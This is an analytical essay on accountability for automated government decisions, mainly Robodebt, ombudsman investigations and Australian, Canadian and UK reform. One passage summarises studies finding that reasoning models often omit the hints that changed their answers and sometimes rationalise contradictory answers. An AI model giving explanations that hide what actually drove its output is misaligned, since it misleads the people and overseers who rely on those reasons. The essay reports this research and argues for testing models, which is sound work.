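The European Research Council (ERC), which funds research for the EU, has approached the problem by restricting how reviewers use AI. Its *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) forbids them to have AI assess a proposal, or summarise it so that they can avoid reading it in full, even if the model runs on their own computer and shares no data. Reviewers may use AI to correct grammar or search for information on a topic. They may also use a secure tool to turn their bullet points into paragraphs, if it adds no new judgements.

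These distinctions are sensible, but an outsider cannot apply them without a record. A reviewer who asked a chatbot to polish a paragraph and one who asked it to find weaknesses in the proposal may submit equally fluent reviews. If the experts saved what they typed and what the tool produced, EISMEA could tell these uses apart and see whether anyone had disclosed confidential text. It would need the saved output because a chatbot can answer the same question differently the next day, and its supplier may have changed the model by then. Honest experts would bear most of the extra work, since someone who broke the rules could leave out the evidence, but EISMEA could more easily act against an expert who made a false declaration than against one who declared nothing.

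### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can also write the official reasons. Pasquale describes a Nevada plan for unemployment benefit appeals. A Google service would read the hearing transcript and evidence, recommend a result and draft the reasons. A human referee would then sign or revise the ruling. The state expected this to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes.

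How such reasons relate to the result depends on the information the model was given. Suppose the rent agency uses one program to refuse the subsidy, then gives a language model the application and the word "refused", but no information about the duplicated pay or the old limit. The model may write a persuasive paragraph about missing documents, because letters refusing benefits often mention them. The applicant would then spend her 28 days collecting documents.

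Experiments suggest that even the model that made a recommendation may not explain it reliably. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. In a benefit appeal, the equivalent of a hint might be an earlier refusal on the file or the claimant's surname, which are the kinds of influence a reviewer most needs to know about.

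Arcuschin and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), tested models without planting hints. They asked pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o mini rationalised in this way in 13 per cent of cases, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning did so in only 0.04 per cent, so the rate varies greatly between models and tests. The models in both studies are now old, and an agency would need to test its own. But both studies looked at reasoning that a model wrote before answering. There is less reason to believe that an explanation written afterwards, to support a result already fixed, describes how that result arose.

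An official's stated reasons can be rationalisations, as a model's can, but a model is easier to check in one respect. An agency can have it decide the same case hundreds of times under different surnames, with no memory of its earlier decisions, which a tribunal cannot do with an official. The agency has to run this test, though, rather than treat the model's own explanation as evidence.

Language models can also get facts wrong. Pasquale cites court orders, drafted with AI by the staff of two US federal judges, that misquoted state law and referred to people who were not in the case. A referee could catch such errors by checking each statement against the file, but five minutes is very little time to do that for a whole hearing. Experts he quotes warned that a Nevada court cannot replace the referee's judgement with its own, so a mistake in a decision the referee signs may be hard to undo.

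Pasquale's main objection is that a decision-maker has a duty to think about the case, even if the model's draft is correct. He relies on *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case in which a minister who had to consider written submissions about a sacred site relied on a summary of them. The judges held that he had to know what the submissions themselves contained. On that reasoning, a referee who reads only the model's draft has not considered the claimant's case. The ruling interpreted one statute, and Pasquale accepts that a minister who receives 700 pages need not read every one. He also notes that American law puts more weight on explaining a decision than on considering the material, so the argument would be harder to make in Nevada.

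He adds that a language model only predicts words and has no felt experience of what a refusal means to a claimant. This point is less persuasive for questions about dates and wages, which a model may well answer accurately. The argument from *Tickner* does not depend on this point, because it rests on whom the legislature told to decide.

An agency can avoid much of the problem by having a model write the letter from the decision record. If the record contains the income, its source, the limit and the official's view on hardship, the model only has to put these into plain language, and the official can check the letter against the record line by line. Without a record, a model that writes better makes the problem worse, because a convincing letter may persuade people not to challenge a bad decision.

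### What can replace a missing explanation

If an agency cannot reconstruct how it reached a decision, it can have an official decide the case again. If a program refused someone a rent subsidy, for example, the official needs to know what the applicant earned and whether she might lose her home, but not why the program refused her. The official can then give reasons for the new decision and vouch for them. This works best if the official does not see the program's result first, since that could influence the second decision. But a new decision helps only the person who asked for it, and it leaves the faulty program running. This approach also fails where the law binds the reviewer to the software's result, as in aged care.

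Rerunning the case with changed inputs reveals more about the software. If removing the duplicated pay turns the refusal into an approval, the duplicate made the difference. The agency needs the original inputs and the same version of the program, so this method also depends on good records.

Changing one input at a time can mislead when several factors overlap. Suppose a learned model refuses anyone who has irregular income or a short tenancy, and the applicant has both. Changing either one alone would not alter the result, so a careless tester would conclude that neither mattered, when each was enough to refuse her. The tester has to change them together as well, and a model with 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs to try. An agency that chooses which changes to report can also pick the ones that make its system look sensible.

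Outside testing can cover thousands of cases and show whether a system makes more mistakes with some groups than with others, which an applicant could not see from her own file. But an average does not explain an individual result. If a test finds that 3 per cent of refusals are wrong, someone who was refused still does not know whether her refusal is one of them.

A court or tribunal can also set aside a decision that the agency cannot account for. The agency then bears the consequences of poor records, which it could have prevented by keeping better ones. This remedy works well for a penalty or debt, because the person gets the money back or no longer owes it, but someone who applied for a benefit still has to wait for another decision. Courts do not always set aside decisions that lack proper reasons. In *Ex parte Palme* (2003), Australia's High Court held that a minister's failure to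 give proper reasons for cancelling a visa did not by itself make the cancellation invalid.

It would be best to pay the rent applicant while an official decides her case afresh, and then to rerun the original decision to find out who else the error affected. The agency could recover the money if the refusal turned out to be right, although it might not get all of it back from a poor tenant.

### Can strong review make up for a weak explanation?

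The NSW Ombudsman suggested that in some situations a process that can be reviewed very thoroughly might need less explanation. The case for this is strongest when an agency selects claims for fraud checks. If the agency published exactly what raised a claimant's score, dishonest claimants could adjust their claims to avoid a check. The agency can reasonably withhold those details if an independent auditor can see the model, test it and examine a random sample of the people it selected. Claimants lose little as long as they have two protections, neither of which the Dutch parents had: the check does them no harm, and an official tells them what is wrong with their claim before acting on it.

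The suggestion works less well for a refusal or penalty, because most reviews start with a complaint, and people need some explanation to know that they should complain. A tribunal with full access to the rent agency's records would not help an applicant who assumed that her income was over the limit. Most of the job seekers whom DEWR asked for more information about their cancelled payments never replied, although money was available. A right of review that depends on people coming forward will miss many people with good cases.

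Reviewing decisions without waiting for complaints is a better substitute. An agency that refused 50,000 people a year and rechecked a random 2 per cent of those refusals would examine 1,000 of them, and would almost certainly find a fault that affected one in a hundred. The other 49,000 people would benefit only if the agency went back and corrected their cases. Those whose problem was rare or unique to their case would still have to find it themselves.

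Strong review can therefore excuse an agency from explaining how a model works, an explanation few applicants could use anyway. The agency must still give the facts and the rule behind a particular result. The rent applicant did not need to know how the program calculated an average, but without the figure of $642 and its source she could not find the week that her employer had reported twice.

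## How ombudsmen find faults in automated systems, and what they miss

Ombudsmen rely mostly on complaints, and few people know that a program caused their empty bank account or unexplained debt, so faulty software is hard for ombudsmen to find. Complaints did lead the Commonwealth Ombudsman to Robodebt, the Australian debt-recovery scheme, within four months of its full launch. But the office's 2017 report did not settle whether the scheme was legal, and the government used the report to defend the scheme for more than two years.

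### From complaints to a public report

A single complaint seldom exposes a faulty program, because the agency can correct that person's case without asking what went wrong. Investigators have to notice that many cases went wrong in the same way, and whether they do depends partly on how they categorise complaints. The Commonwealth Ombudsman began recording Robodebt complaints under their own code in November 2016, two months after the full rollout started, so its count leaves out the earliest ones. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, by acting Ombudsman Richard Glenn (2017), reported 241 complaints by the end of January 2017.

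The Department of Human Services (DHS), since renamed Services Australia, sent Robodebt notices to 126,571 people in 2016, and only about one in 500 of them had complained to the Ombudsman. The scheme was so large that these complaints were enough to reveal a pattern. At the same rate, the 964 job seekers who unlawfully lost their payments would have made about two complaints in total. The Ombudsman learned of that fault from the head of the department and a welfare organisation.

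When investigators suspect a pattern, they ask the agency for documents such as business rules, template letters and legal advice. This is often the first time anyone outside the agency can compare the software's rules with the statute. If the law is unclear, the ombudsman can commission a legal opinion, as the NSW Ombudsman did for the bank orders, or urge the agency to get one.

Before publishing, the ombudsman shows the agency a draft. This is fair to the agency and can make the report more accurate. Services Australia, for example, had good reason to object to the word "overturned" in the draft about job seekers. But seeing the draft also lets an agency argue for milder wording. The ombudsman then publishes the report with its recommendations, which the agency can reject.

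### How an average became a debt

Australian law based a person's benefit on what they earned each fortnight. The tax office usually knew only what an employer had paid them over a longer period, often a whole year. Robodebt divided that total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights. Her employer reports $13,000 for the full year. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $100.

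| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight while on benefit | $0 | $500 |
| Reduction in benefit per fortnight | $0 | $200 |
| Apparent overpayment over 13 fortnights | $0 | $2,600 |

She reported her income correctly and owes nothing, but the averaged figures produce a debt of $2,600. A 10 per cent "recovery fee" could raise it to $2,860. Averaging could also make a debt too small. DHS told Glenn's office that it had never modelled how often averaging made debts too large or too small.

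DHS had compared its records with tax data for years, but used a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Officers looked into about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year and could use legal powers to get pay records from employers. DHS planned about 783,000 reviews for 2016-17 and stopped using those powers. Recipients now had to prove what they had earned, sometimes more than five years earlier.

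In August 2022 a new government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers to gather evidence, led by the former Queensland chief justice Catherine Holmes. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), reproduces the overview from her final report. DHS's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Staff had left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people had made contact, so DHS could have expected to use averages for most of the rest. By 27 January 2017 it had used averages to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system.

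People who did respond could still end up with a false debt. Glenn described a casual security guard, Mr S, who confirmed the annual figure on the screen because it was correct. The system averaged it and calculated a debt of $3,777.43. His former employer had gone out of business, so he could not get payslips. After he asked for a reassessment and entered more detail about his earnings, DHS reduced the debt to zero.

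### "Accurate" on the information available

Glenn's report came out on 10 April 2017. He criticised the unclear letters, the poor help for people who rang up and the automatic recovery fee. He thought it unfair to make people find old pay records when they lacked DHS's powers to obtain them. He also suggested that DHS test a large sample of its debts.

But he said he was satisfied that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS". That could be true of almost any calculation. An agency that knows only someone's annual income can correctly divide it by 26, but the legal question was whether the result proved what the person had earned in a particular fortnight.

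Glenn's own case studies suggested that it did not. He listed five people whose debts fell from a total of $16,211 to $1,210 when DHS recalculated them after they objected. These cases show how inaccurate a debt based on an average could be, but not how often the system was wrong, because people with large errors are more likely to complain.

### What the departments told the Ombudsman

The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for social security policy. In 2014, its own lawyers advised it that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) traces what happened to that advice when the Ombudsman began asking questions.

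In January 2017, on the day of the first meeting with the Ombudsman's staff, a DSS official phoned an in-house lawyer about averaging. The lawyer later recalled being told that the department needed a legal justification for it. She advised by email, in a few sentences that cited no statute or case, that DSS could use an average as a last resort.

On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked DSS for any legal advice about averaging, "either in the past" or in connection with Robodebt. A DSS lawyer found the 2014 advice and told her colleagues that the request seemed to cover it, and her manager agreed. Two policy officials argued that the Ombudsman wanted only advice about using averaging as a last resort. At first, DSS sent only the newer advice.

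When the office pressed for more, DSS handed over the 2014 advice and claimed that DHS had since resolved the legal concern by changing its plans so that people could correct the tax data. The Royal Commission found this untrue, because the plan had always let people correct the data. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of DSS, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and called this serious corrupt conduct. It cleared another DSS official whom the Royal Commission had referred to it over the same investigation.

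DHS concentrated on the wording of the report. After the Ombudsman's office sent an outline at the end of January, one DHS official told colleagues they had a chance to "effectively co-write the report". He reasoned that the office was short of time and might copy and paste whatever DHS suggested. Another hoped to get the sections on accuracy and fairness removed, and objected even to words such as "improve" because they implied something was wrong. Jason McNamara, a former senior DHS official, told the Royal Commission he had been trying to influence the Ombudsman, according to InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022).

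### Why Glenn left out the legal question

An earlier draft of Glenn's report had raised the question of whether Robodebt was legal. He told the Royal Commission that he removed the passage because his staff had doubts but "couldn't land a crisp, contrary view". Holmes thought he should have kept it. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious to senior ACT public servant* reports that she identified at least seven reasons to doubt the scheme, including that DSS's advice had not convinced his own staff. He could have obtained outside legal advice or formally recommended that DHS do so. Holmes concluded that the report gave Robodebt a "veneer of legitimacy" and that the investigation "did more harm than good".

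The legal scholar Matthew Groves (2025), in *The Ombudsman and Robodebt*, agrees that the office deserved strong criticism, but asks whether its silence on legality was a mistake it was entitled to make. The suggestion has some merit. An ombudsman can also do damage by accusing an agency of illegality without good grounds, and two departments had assured Glenn that they were complying with the law.

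But without calling the scheme unlawful, he could have told readers that its lawfulness was an open question, as the passage he deleted would have done. And the published report did comment on the law, stating that the system's business rules accurately captured the requirements of the legislation. Readers could reasonably take that as approval.

According to the Royal Commission's overview, ministers and officials cited the report as proof that Robodebt was lawful whenever journalists, opposition politicians, welfare groups, academics or a Senate committee criticised the scheme.

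The office raised the legality of averaging again in 2018, but DHS dissuaded it from mentioning the issue in a follow-up report. In that report, published in April 2019, the office was "pleased" to find significant progress on the eight recommendations from 2017, all of which DHS had accepted (Commonwealth Ombudsman 2019). A month earlier, government lawyers had advised DHS that averaging could not establish the debt that one woman was challenging in court. An agency can carry out every recommendation and still act unlawfully if none of them deals with the central fault.

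### The duty to assist

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made five recommendations about the Ombudsman. Australia's Parliament put two of them into law with the *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Act 2025*, in force since 15 February 2025.

Under a new section 32 of the Ombudsman Act, the head of a federal agency must ensure that the agency uses its "best endeavours" to assist the Ombudsman, and individual officials must do the same. Holmes had proposed this duty only for investigations, but the Act applies it to all the Ombudsman's functions. Edward Fellows notes in *Bills Digest No. 22, 2024-25* that the Act goes further than her recommendations in some respects. Section 32 sets no penalty for officials who breach the duty.

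The Act also lets investigators search an agency's electronic records from their own offices after giving written notice. Holmes had wanted the Ombudsman to have a power like the Auditor-General's. An agency head who does not give investigators reasonable help with remote access commits an offence, unless the access would put the records or the system at unacceptable risk. The fine is 10 penalty units, the unit Australian statutes use to set fines. The Attorney-General can also issue a certificate that bars investigators from some documents.

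The remaining recommendations needed less legislation. Holmes wanted the Ombudsman to log its communications with an agency under investigation, which would make it easier to find out later who had suggested a change to a draft. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report* (2023), an internal plan released under freedom of information law, set a deadline of August 2023 for requiring such records. Holmes also wanted agencies' lawyers to oversee the agencies' dealings with the Ombudsman. This would have been useful at DSS, where the lawyers thought the 2014 advice was within the request but left the decision to the policy officials. The National Anti-Corruption Commission stated in March 2026 that the reforms to agencies' responses were in place.

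Greater willingness to use the evidence and powers it already had would have helped Glenn's office more than wider powers. Remote access might have led investigators to the 2014 advice without DSS's help, and to the instructions behind it, which would have shown that DSS's explanation was false. But the office could already demand documents in 2017, and the DSS lawyer reminded her colleagues that they would have very limited grounds to resist a formal notice from the Ombudsman. The office relied on an informal request, and Glenn's report thanked DHS for its cooperation. The office also had the 2014 advice before Glenn published.

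The best evidence that the office has changed is its 2025 report on job seekers, in which it called the cancellations contrary to law. Its performance targets are less encouraging. Documents released with the internal plan show that for 2023-24 the office aimed to have agencies accept 75 per cent of its formal recommendations. An ombudsman can meet such a target by asking for less, and the 2017 Robodebt investigation would have exceeded it despite its shortcomings, because every recommendation was accepted.

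No official will face criminal charges over what the departments told the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission decided not to refer Wilson to prosecutors because key admissions from its investigation could not be used in a criminal trial. All the investigations that followed from the Royal Commission are now complete, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).

### How long the public waited

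| Case | Fault began | Investigation opened | First public report by an ombudsman | Months from fault to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | July 2015 | January 2017 | April 2017, with no finding of illegality | 21 |
| Bank orders | January 2016 | March 2016 | November 2021 | 70 |
| Job seekers | April 2022 | February 2025 | August 2025 | 40 |
| Aged care | November 2025 | April 2026 | October 2026 | 11 |

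A court declared the Robodebt method unlawful in November 2019, 52 months after DHS staff began applying it by hand, before the online system was introduced.

The NSW Ombudsman started investigating the bank orders within about two months but did not suggest outside legal advice until December 2018. It took almost three more years to publish a legal opinion, and its formal findings followed in April 2024. Getting legal advice at the start would have saved much of that time. For the job seekers, most of the delay came before the investigation. The Ombudsman opened its inquiry 34 months after the fault began and produced a report about six months later, so a faster investigation would have made little difference to them.

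The aged care investigation was comparatively quick, partly because the fault was easy to see. Assessors knew they could no longer override the software, and they and others complained publicly. Glenn's investigation was the fastest, at about three months, but it missed the most important problem.

### Counting systems before anyone complains

An ombudsman could find faults sooner if it knew which systems agencies were using. In January 2023 the NSW Ombudsman began trying to list them, and it published the result in March 2024. Its letter to a federal parliamentary inquiry, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), calls this the first attempt to map automated decisions in the state. The list contains 275 systems and tools, including some that agencies or local councils only planned to use within the next three years.

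The real total could be higher or lower. Agencies reported the systems themselves, and the Ombudsman did not use its investigative powers to check. An official might not think of a 15-year-old program that sends out penalty letters as "automated decision-making", and some of the planned tools may never come into use. Being listed also doesn't mean anyone has checked whether a system is lawful.

The NSW Ombudsman's *Submission to Portfolio Committee No. 1* (2023) pointed out that agencies had no general legal duty to tell people whether a decision about them was automated. The state's assessment framework for AI projects applied only to projects above certain levels of cost or risk, or with certain funding. Systems that didn't count as AI could fall outside it. The office also found no public record of how many agencies had completed the required assessments.

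Federal agencies publish very little about their systems. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which oversees freedom of information, looked at the websites of 23 agencies that legislation allows to automate decisions. Elizabeth Carroll (2026), in *Automated decision‑making and public reporting*, summarises what it found in the information that agencies must publish about their work:

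- 17 per cent, or four agencies, disclosed that they used automated decision-making.
- 39 per cent, or nine, mentioned it without confirming that they used it.
- 43 per cent, or ten, did not mention it.
- None had published a policy or guidelines on it.

Some of the ten agencies may have nothing to disclose, because they may not be using their permission to automate decisions. But a review that starts from agencies with permission will miss agencies that automate decisions without it, as Revenue NSW did at state level, and those agencies' systems are the most likely to be unlawful.

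A new federal duty, due to begin on 10 December 2026, will require organisations covered by federal privacy law, including most government agencies, to state in their privacy policies whether they use software to make or substantially shape decisions that significantly affect people. The policies must also describe the kinds of decisions and personal information involved. This should give ombudsmen and welfare lawyers a better idea of where to look, but people whose payments have stopped are unlikely to check a privacy policy first.

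### What courts and consultants did

Ombudsmen can't force an agency to stop, as their critics rightly say. A court can, but the courts were slow to consider Robodebt. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which then carried out merits review of federal decisions, cancelled some of the debts because an average alone could not prove what someone had earned. DHS corrected those people's debts but went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so few outsiders knew about them. In August 2018 a law firm's draft advice to DSS reached the same conclusion as the tribunal, but DSS neither had the advice finalised nor acted on it.

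Two people took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first, *Masterton*, DHS recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before the court could rule on averaging. The government settled the second, *Amato*, after its Solicitor-General advised that averages could not support the debts. As part of the settlement, the court declared in November 2019 that averaged income data could not establish that a debt existed. The government later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

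This was far more than the Ombudsman had achieved, and the threat of a binding ruling made the difference. But it depended on individuals being willing to sue, and *Masterton* shows that an agency can delay a ruling by conceding one case at a time. An ombudsman's investigation doesn't end when the agency concedes a complainant's case. The NSW Ombudsman, for instance, reported on the bank orders even though no court had ruled on them.

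Outside consultants sometimes have the technical skills that ombudsmen lack. Deloitte read the code behind the job seeker penalties and found that nobody could trace it to the statute, a problem investigators might not have found from policy documents alone. But consultants work for the agency, and their findings may never reach it formally. In 2017 the government hired PricewaterhouseCoopers to help fix parts of Robodebt, and DHS never took delivery of the firm's critical report. A technical audit protects the public only if the agency has to accept and publish it.

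The NSW Ombudsman has acknowledged that ombudsmen lack the deep technical skills needed to examine some AI systems. This mattered little when the faults were legal, as with averaging, the bank orders and the cancellations. But the aged care investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were right. Investigators will need statisticians more often as agencies adopt models trained on data.

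An ombudsman can also ask a tribunal to decide a legal question that the ombudsman cannot. Glenn told the Royal Commission he should have done this, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023). Holmes recommended preserving the power when a new tribunal replaced the old one. If Glenn had used it in early 2017, the question of whether averaging was legal would have gone to an independent body about two years before the Federal Court cases, and DHS could not have ended the matter by cancelling one person's debt.

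## Rules that would keep automated decisions accountable

Australia has no general law on which decisions federal agencies may automate, or what they must do before automating them. In July 2023, the Robodebt royal commission urged the government to consider one, and the government is still developing it. Most reformers agree that agencies should tell people when software has decided their case and let them challenge the result. They disagree more about whether software should ever exercise a discretion.

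### Should software exercise discretion?

The simplest rule is never to fully automate a decision that involves discretion. The Administrative Review Council, which advised the federal government on administrative law, took this view in 2004, writing that where an official has a discretion, "the process should not be fully automated". Anderson (2025), in *Use of automated decision-making by government*, a submission he made as Commonwealth Ombudsman, asked for a legal prohibition. He considered an exception for agencies that could guarantee compliance with administrative law, but doubted that any agency could give a meaningful and binding guarantee, or that people would get prompt and full redress if the system failed. The slow and incomplete compensation of the job seekers suggests that his doubt about redress was reasonable.

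A ban is also fairly easy to enforce, because an auditor can look for the word "may" in a statute and then ask which official made the choice. But under the NSW Ombudsman's broad definition of discretion, a ban could stop an agency from automatically waiving late fees for everyone in a flooded town. A legislature can also get around a ban by removing the discretion, as happened in aged care.

The Council preferred software that supports an official who makes the decision. A program can collect documents, calculate amounts and point out conflicting evidence, which leaves the official more time for judgement. Anderson warned that a "human in the loop" can be deceptive, because the official may simply sign off on the output. A law that relies on officials therefore has to define how much they must do. Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is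 "no meaningful human involvement". A decision where the official only clicks "approve" should count as solely automated, but courts will have to decide what "meaningful" requires in less obvious cases. They could assess the official's involvement using the tests of time, access, authority, seniority and rejections described earlier.

A legislature that wants fast and consistent decisions can instead replace officials' discretion with published rules that anyone can read and any member of parliament can propose changing. Officials then have no discretion to fetter. Finland's law encourages this approach by allowing automation only where a matter needs no individual consideration.

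Rules are difficult to write because they have to anticipate people's circumstances. A legislature could exempt job seekers who turn up later on the day of a missed appointment, but someone who spent that night in hospital and came the next morning would need another exemption. Published rules can also be incomplete. The Australian aged care rules, for example, leave out equations that help determine people's funding. A statute can reduce both problems by setting rules for ordinary cases and leaving the rest to an official. In the rent subsidy example, a program would apply the income limit, and an official would consider whether an applicant over the limit might lose her home.

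The case for letting software exercise discretion depends on results. A person wrongly refused help by a tired or prejudiced official suffers as much as one wrongly refused by a program. If the program makes fewer mistakes, insisting on an official harms more people. Sales, the UK Supreme Court judge, has suggested that automation and AI, used imaginatively, could make administration "more responsive to individual needs". Edward Santow, a former Australian Human Rights Commissioner, and Sarah Sacher oppose much automation of discretion, but they accept in a 2026 article for the University of Technology Sydney that humans "aren't always better than machines at making decisions".

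They also point out that performance is hard to measure here because a discretionary decision has no single right answer. An agency could approximate one by giving a panel of experienced officials plenty of time to decide a sample of cases without seeing the original results. Suppose that in 10,000 cases ordinary officials disagree with the panel 800 times and the software 500 times. The software appears better overall, but if 400 of its 500 errors affect people with irregular earnings, that group bears most of the harm. However, the agency may be able to correct those 400 errors with one change to the program, which is easier than retraining hundreds of officials.

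Good results are a strong reason to use software as an adviser, and perhaps a reason for a legislature to rethink the discretion it wrote into the statute. But while that discretion remains in the statute, an agency may not ignore it because the software performs well.

As a reasonable general rule, legislation could let software grant a discretionary benefit or waive a penalty on published criteria, but require an official to consider every other case individually. Most people would then get a quick answer. The rule would work less well where places are limited, as in the aged care queue, because helping one person makes others wait.

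### Eleven questions for an authorising law

Whichever approach a legislature takes, it has to decide what conditions to attach. In its 2021 report, the NSW Ombudsman suggested questions for lawmakers to settle when they authorise automation. In outline:

- *Visible:* Will people know that software is involved and how it works?
- *Avoidable:* Can someone opt out and have an official decide?
- *Tested:* Who must test the system, when, and against what standard?
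- *Explainable:* What reasons must the agency give the person affected?
- *Accurate:* How often must the system be right, and who measures this?
- *Audited:* What records must the agency keep, and who inspects them?
- *Replicable:* Will the same information produce the same result next year, and if not, can the agency explain the difference?
- *Internally reviewable:* Can someone in the agency reconsider the result?
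- *Externally reviewable:* Can a court, tribunal or other outside body examine it?
- *Compensable:* Can people recover their losses if the system makes a mistake?
- *Private and secure:* How must the agency protect the data?

A legislature need not adopt all of these rules. An opt-out makes little sense for a program that calculates a due date, but it could matter a lot to someone whose disability does not fit a standard form. Some rules also depend on others. People cannot opt out of a system they do not know about, and an auditor cannot replicate a result if the agency has overwritten the data.

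Section 6A of Australia's social security statute, the deeming clause discussed earlier, does not deal with testing, accuracy or opting out, although other parts of the statute give people rights of review. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel now expects new automation clauses to include transparency requirements and safeguards, as set out in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026). But this guidance does not bind Parliament or change older clauses such as section 6A.

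None of the eleven questions directly covers whether the code matches the statute, although the NSW Ombudsman treats that match as a basic requirement of administrative law. A system could score well on the list and still apply the previous version of the law accurately and repeatably, as the job seeker software did.

### Where Australian reform stands

The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public on a framework for automated decisions between November 2024 and January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In May 2026 it was still considering one. On 20 July the government released a joint statement from several ministers on AI and consumer safety (Gadens, *Government announces AI consumer safety priorities*, 2026). One of the priorities was a framework to regulate automated decisions in federal agencies, led by the Attorney-General (Pollock,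 *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026). This put a minister in charge of the work, but the government was promising to develop a framework that the department had already been considering for more than 18 months.

Parliament moved faster to permit automation in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disability. Santow and Sacher wrote that the bill, as Parliament debated it in June 2026, expressly allowed software to make decisions involving discretion and evaluative judgement, potentially including what support a person needs. They would have been less worried by a bill limited to the "low-value, routine claims" that the government had talked of automating. The bill required guidance on automation but did not specify what the guidance had to contain.

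The June bill also weakened review of automated decisions. A more senior officer normally reconsiders important NDIS decisions on request. For automated decisions, the bill replaced this with a power for the scheme's chief executive to intervene at their discretion. Santow and Sacher noted that immigration officials use powers of this kind only in highly exceptional cases. A person whose needs the software had misjudged would therefore have depended on the chief executive's discretion instead of having a right to reconsideration.

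Parliament passed the bill on 19 August, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026). The newsletter abilityNEWS reported that the government had made 63 amendments across the two houses, but that the Greens and independent members still thought the automation powers were too broad.

Less than three weeks later, on 7 September, the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026. The bill would set one standard for the whole federal government, according to Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reported that Chaney told Parliament automation done well can process routine decisions faster and more consistently than people can, freeing officials for complex cases.

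A machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), on a website that tracks Parliament, lists the bill's main provisions. Agencies would have to:

- assess the risks before automating a significant action
- notify the people affected and give them a meaningful explanation
- let an official override high-risk systems
- preserve people's rights of review.

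The bill would also create a public register of systems and let the Commonwealth Ombudsman review and audit them. It would regulate automation that other laws allow, without giving agencies any new power to automate.

The bill would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with specified exceptions. This is close to Anderson's position, but he was not persuaded that even agencies that promised to comply with administrative law should be exempt. An exception for decisions in the applicant's favour would do little harm, but one for any system that another statute authorises could leave almost nothing prohibited, because Parliament can include that authorisation in each new scheme.

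The Labor government has a majority in the House of Representatives, where Chaney introduced the bill, so the bill cannot pass there without Labor's support. It may be more useful as a draft that the Attorney-General could borrow from. Chaney has also cited a survey of her own electorate in which more than 80 per cent of respondents were uncomfortable with automated government decisions about them. Because it covered only one electorate, the survey is weak evidence of national opinion.

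### What Canada and Britain have tried

Canada has had general rules for federal departments since 2019, when the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees the public service, issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. A department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses a system. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score places the system on one of four levels. Software may decide without an official at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels, which cover decisions with serious or lasting effects. Requirements for outside review and explanation are also stricter at higher levels.

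This directs most of the effort to the decisions that matter most, but departments score their own systems. The directive is also an internal government policy, so ministers can change it without Parliament's approval. Anderson supported risk assessments, but only as a supplement to legislation that makes clear when agencies may automate. The job seeker case supports his view, since a reassessment triggered only by software changes would have missed that fault.

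The Canadian directive's levels also depend on the effect of a decision, not on whether the law gives the decision-maker a choice. A low-impact decision may still be discretionary, so a department that follows the directive needs separate legal advice on whether it is fettering a discretion.

Britain has recently made automation easier. The law used to prohibit significant, fully automated decisions, with narrow exceptions. Provisions in force since 5 February 2026 permit them more broadly, subject to safeguards (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). Seven months later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the country's legal protections against AI were patchy and confused. It called for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The government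 had two months to respond to the committee's 20 recommendations.

The committee particularly wanted to stop AI developers from passing liability on to the organisations that use their systems. This would help where a government buys software it cannot inspect. Anderson described two disputes in 2022, one in Victoria and one in New South Wales, in which people sought information about programs used in decisions about them. One program conducted behavioural interviews and the other calculated private rental subsidies. Both requests failed because the supplier, not the agency, held the information. Developers' duties would have mattered less in the cases that ombudsmen investigated, where agencies usually chose the rules themselves.

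A law limited to AI would also miss many of those cases. The committee broadly describes AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act". Robodebt, which divided an annual income by 26, would not fit that description. Canada's directive avoids this gap because it also covers software that follows fixed rules, and Chaney's bill is also about automated decisions in general.

### Which safeguard would have caught which failure?

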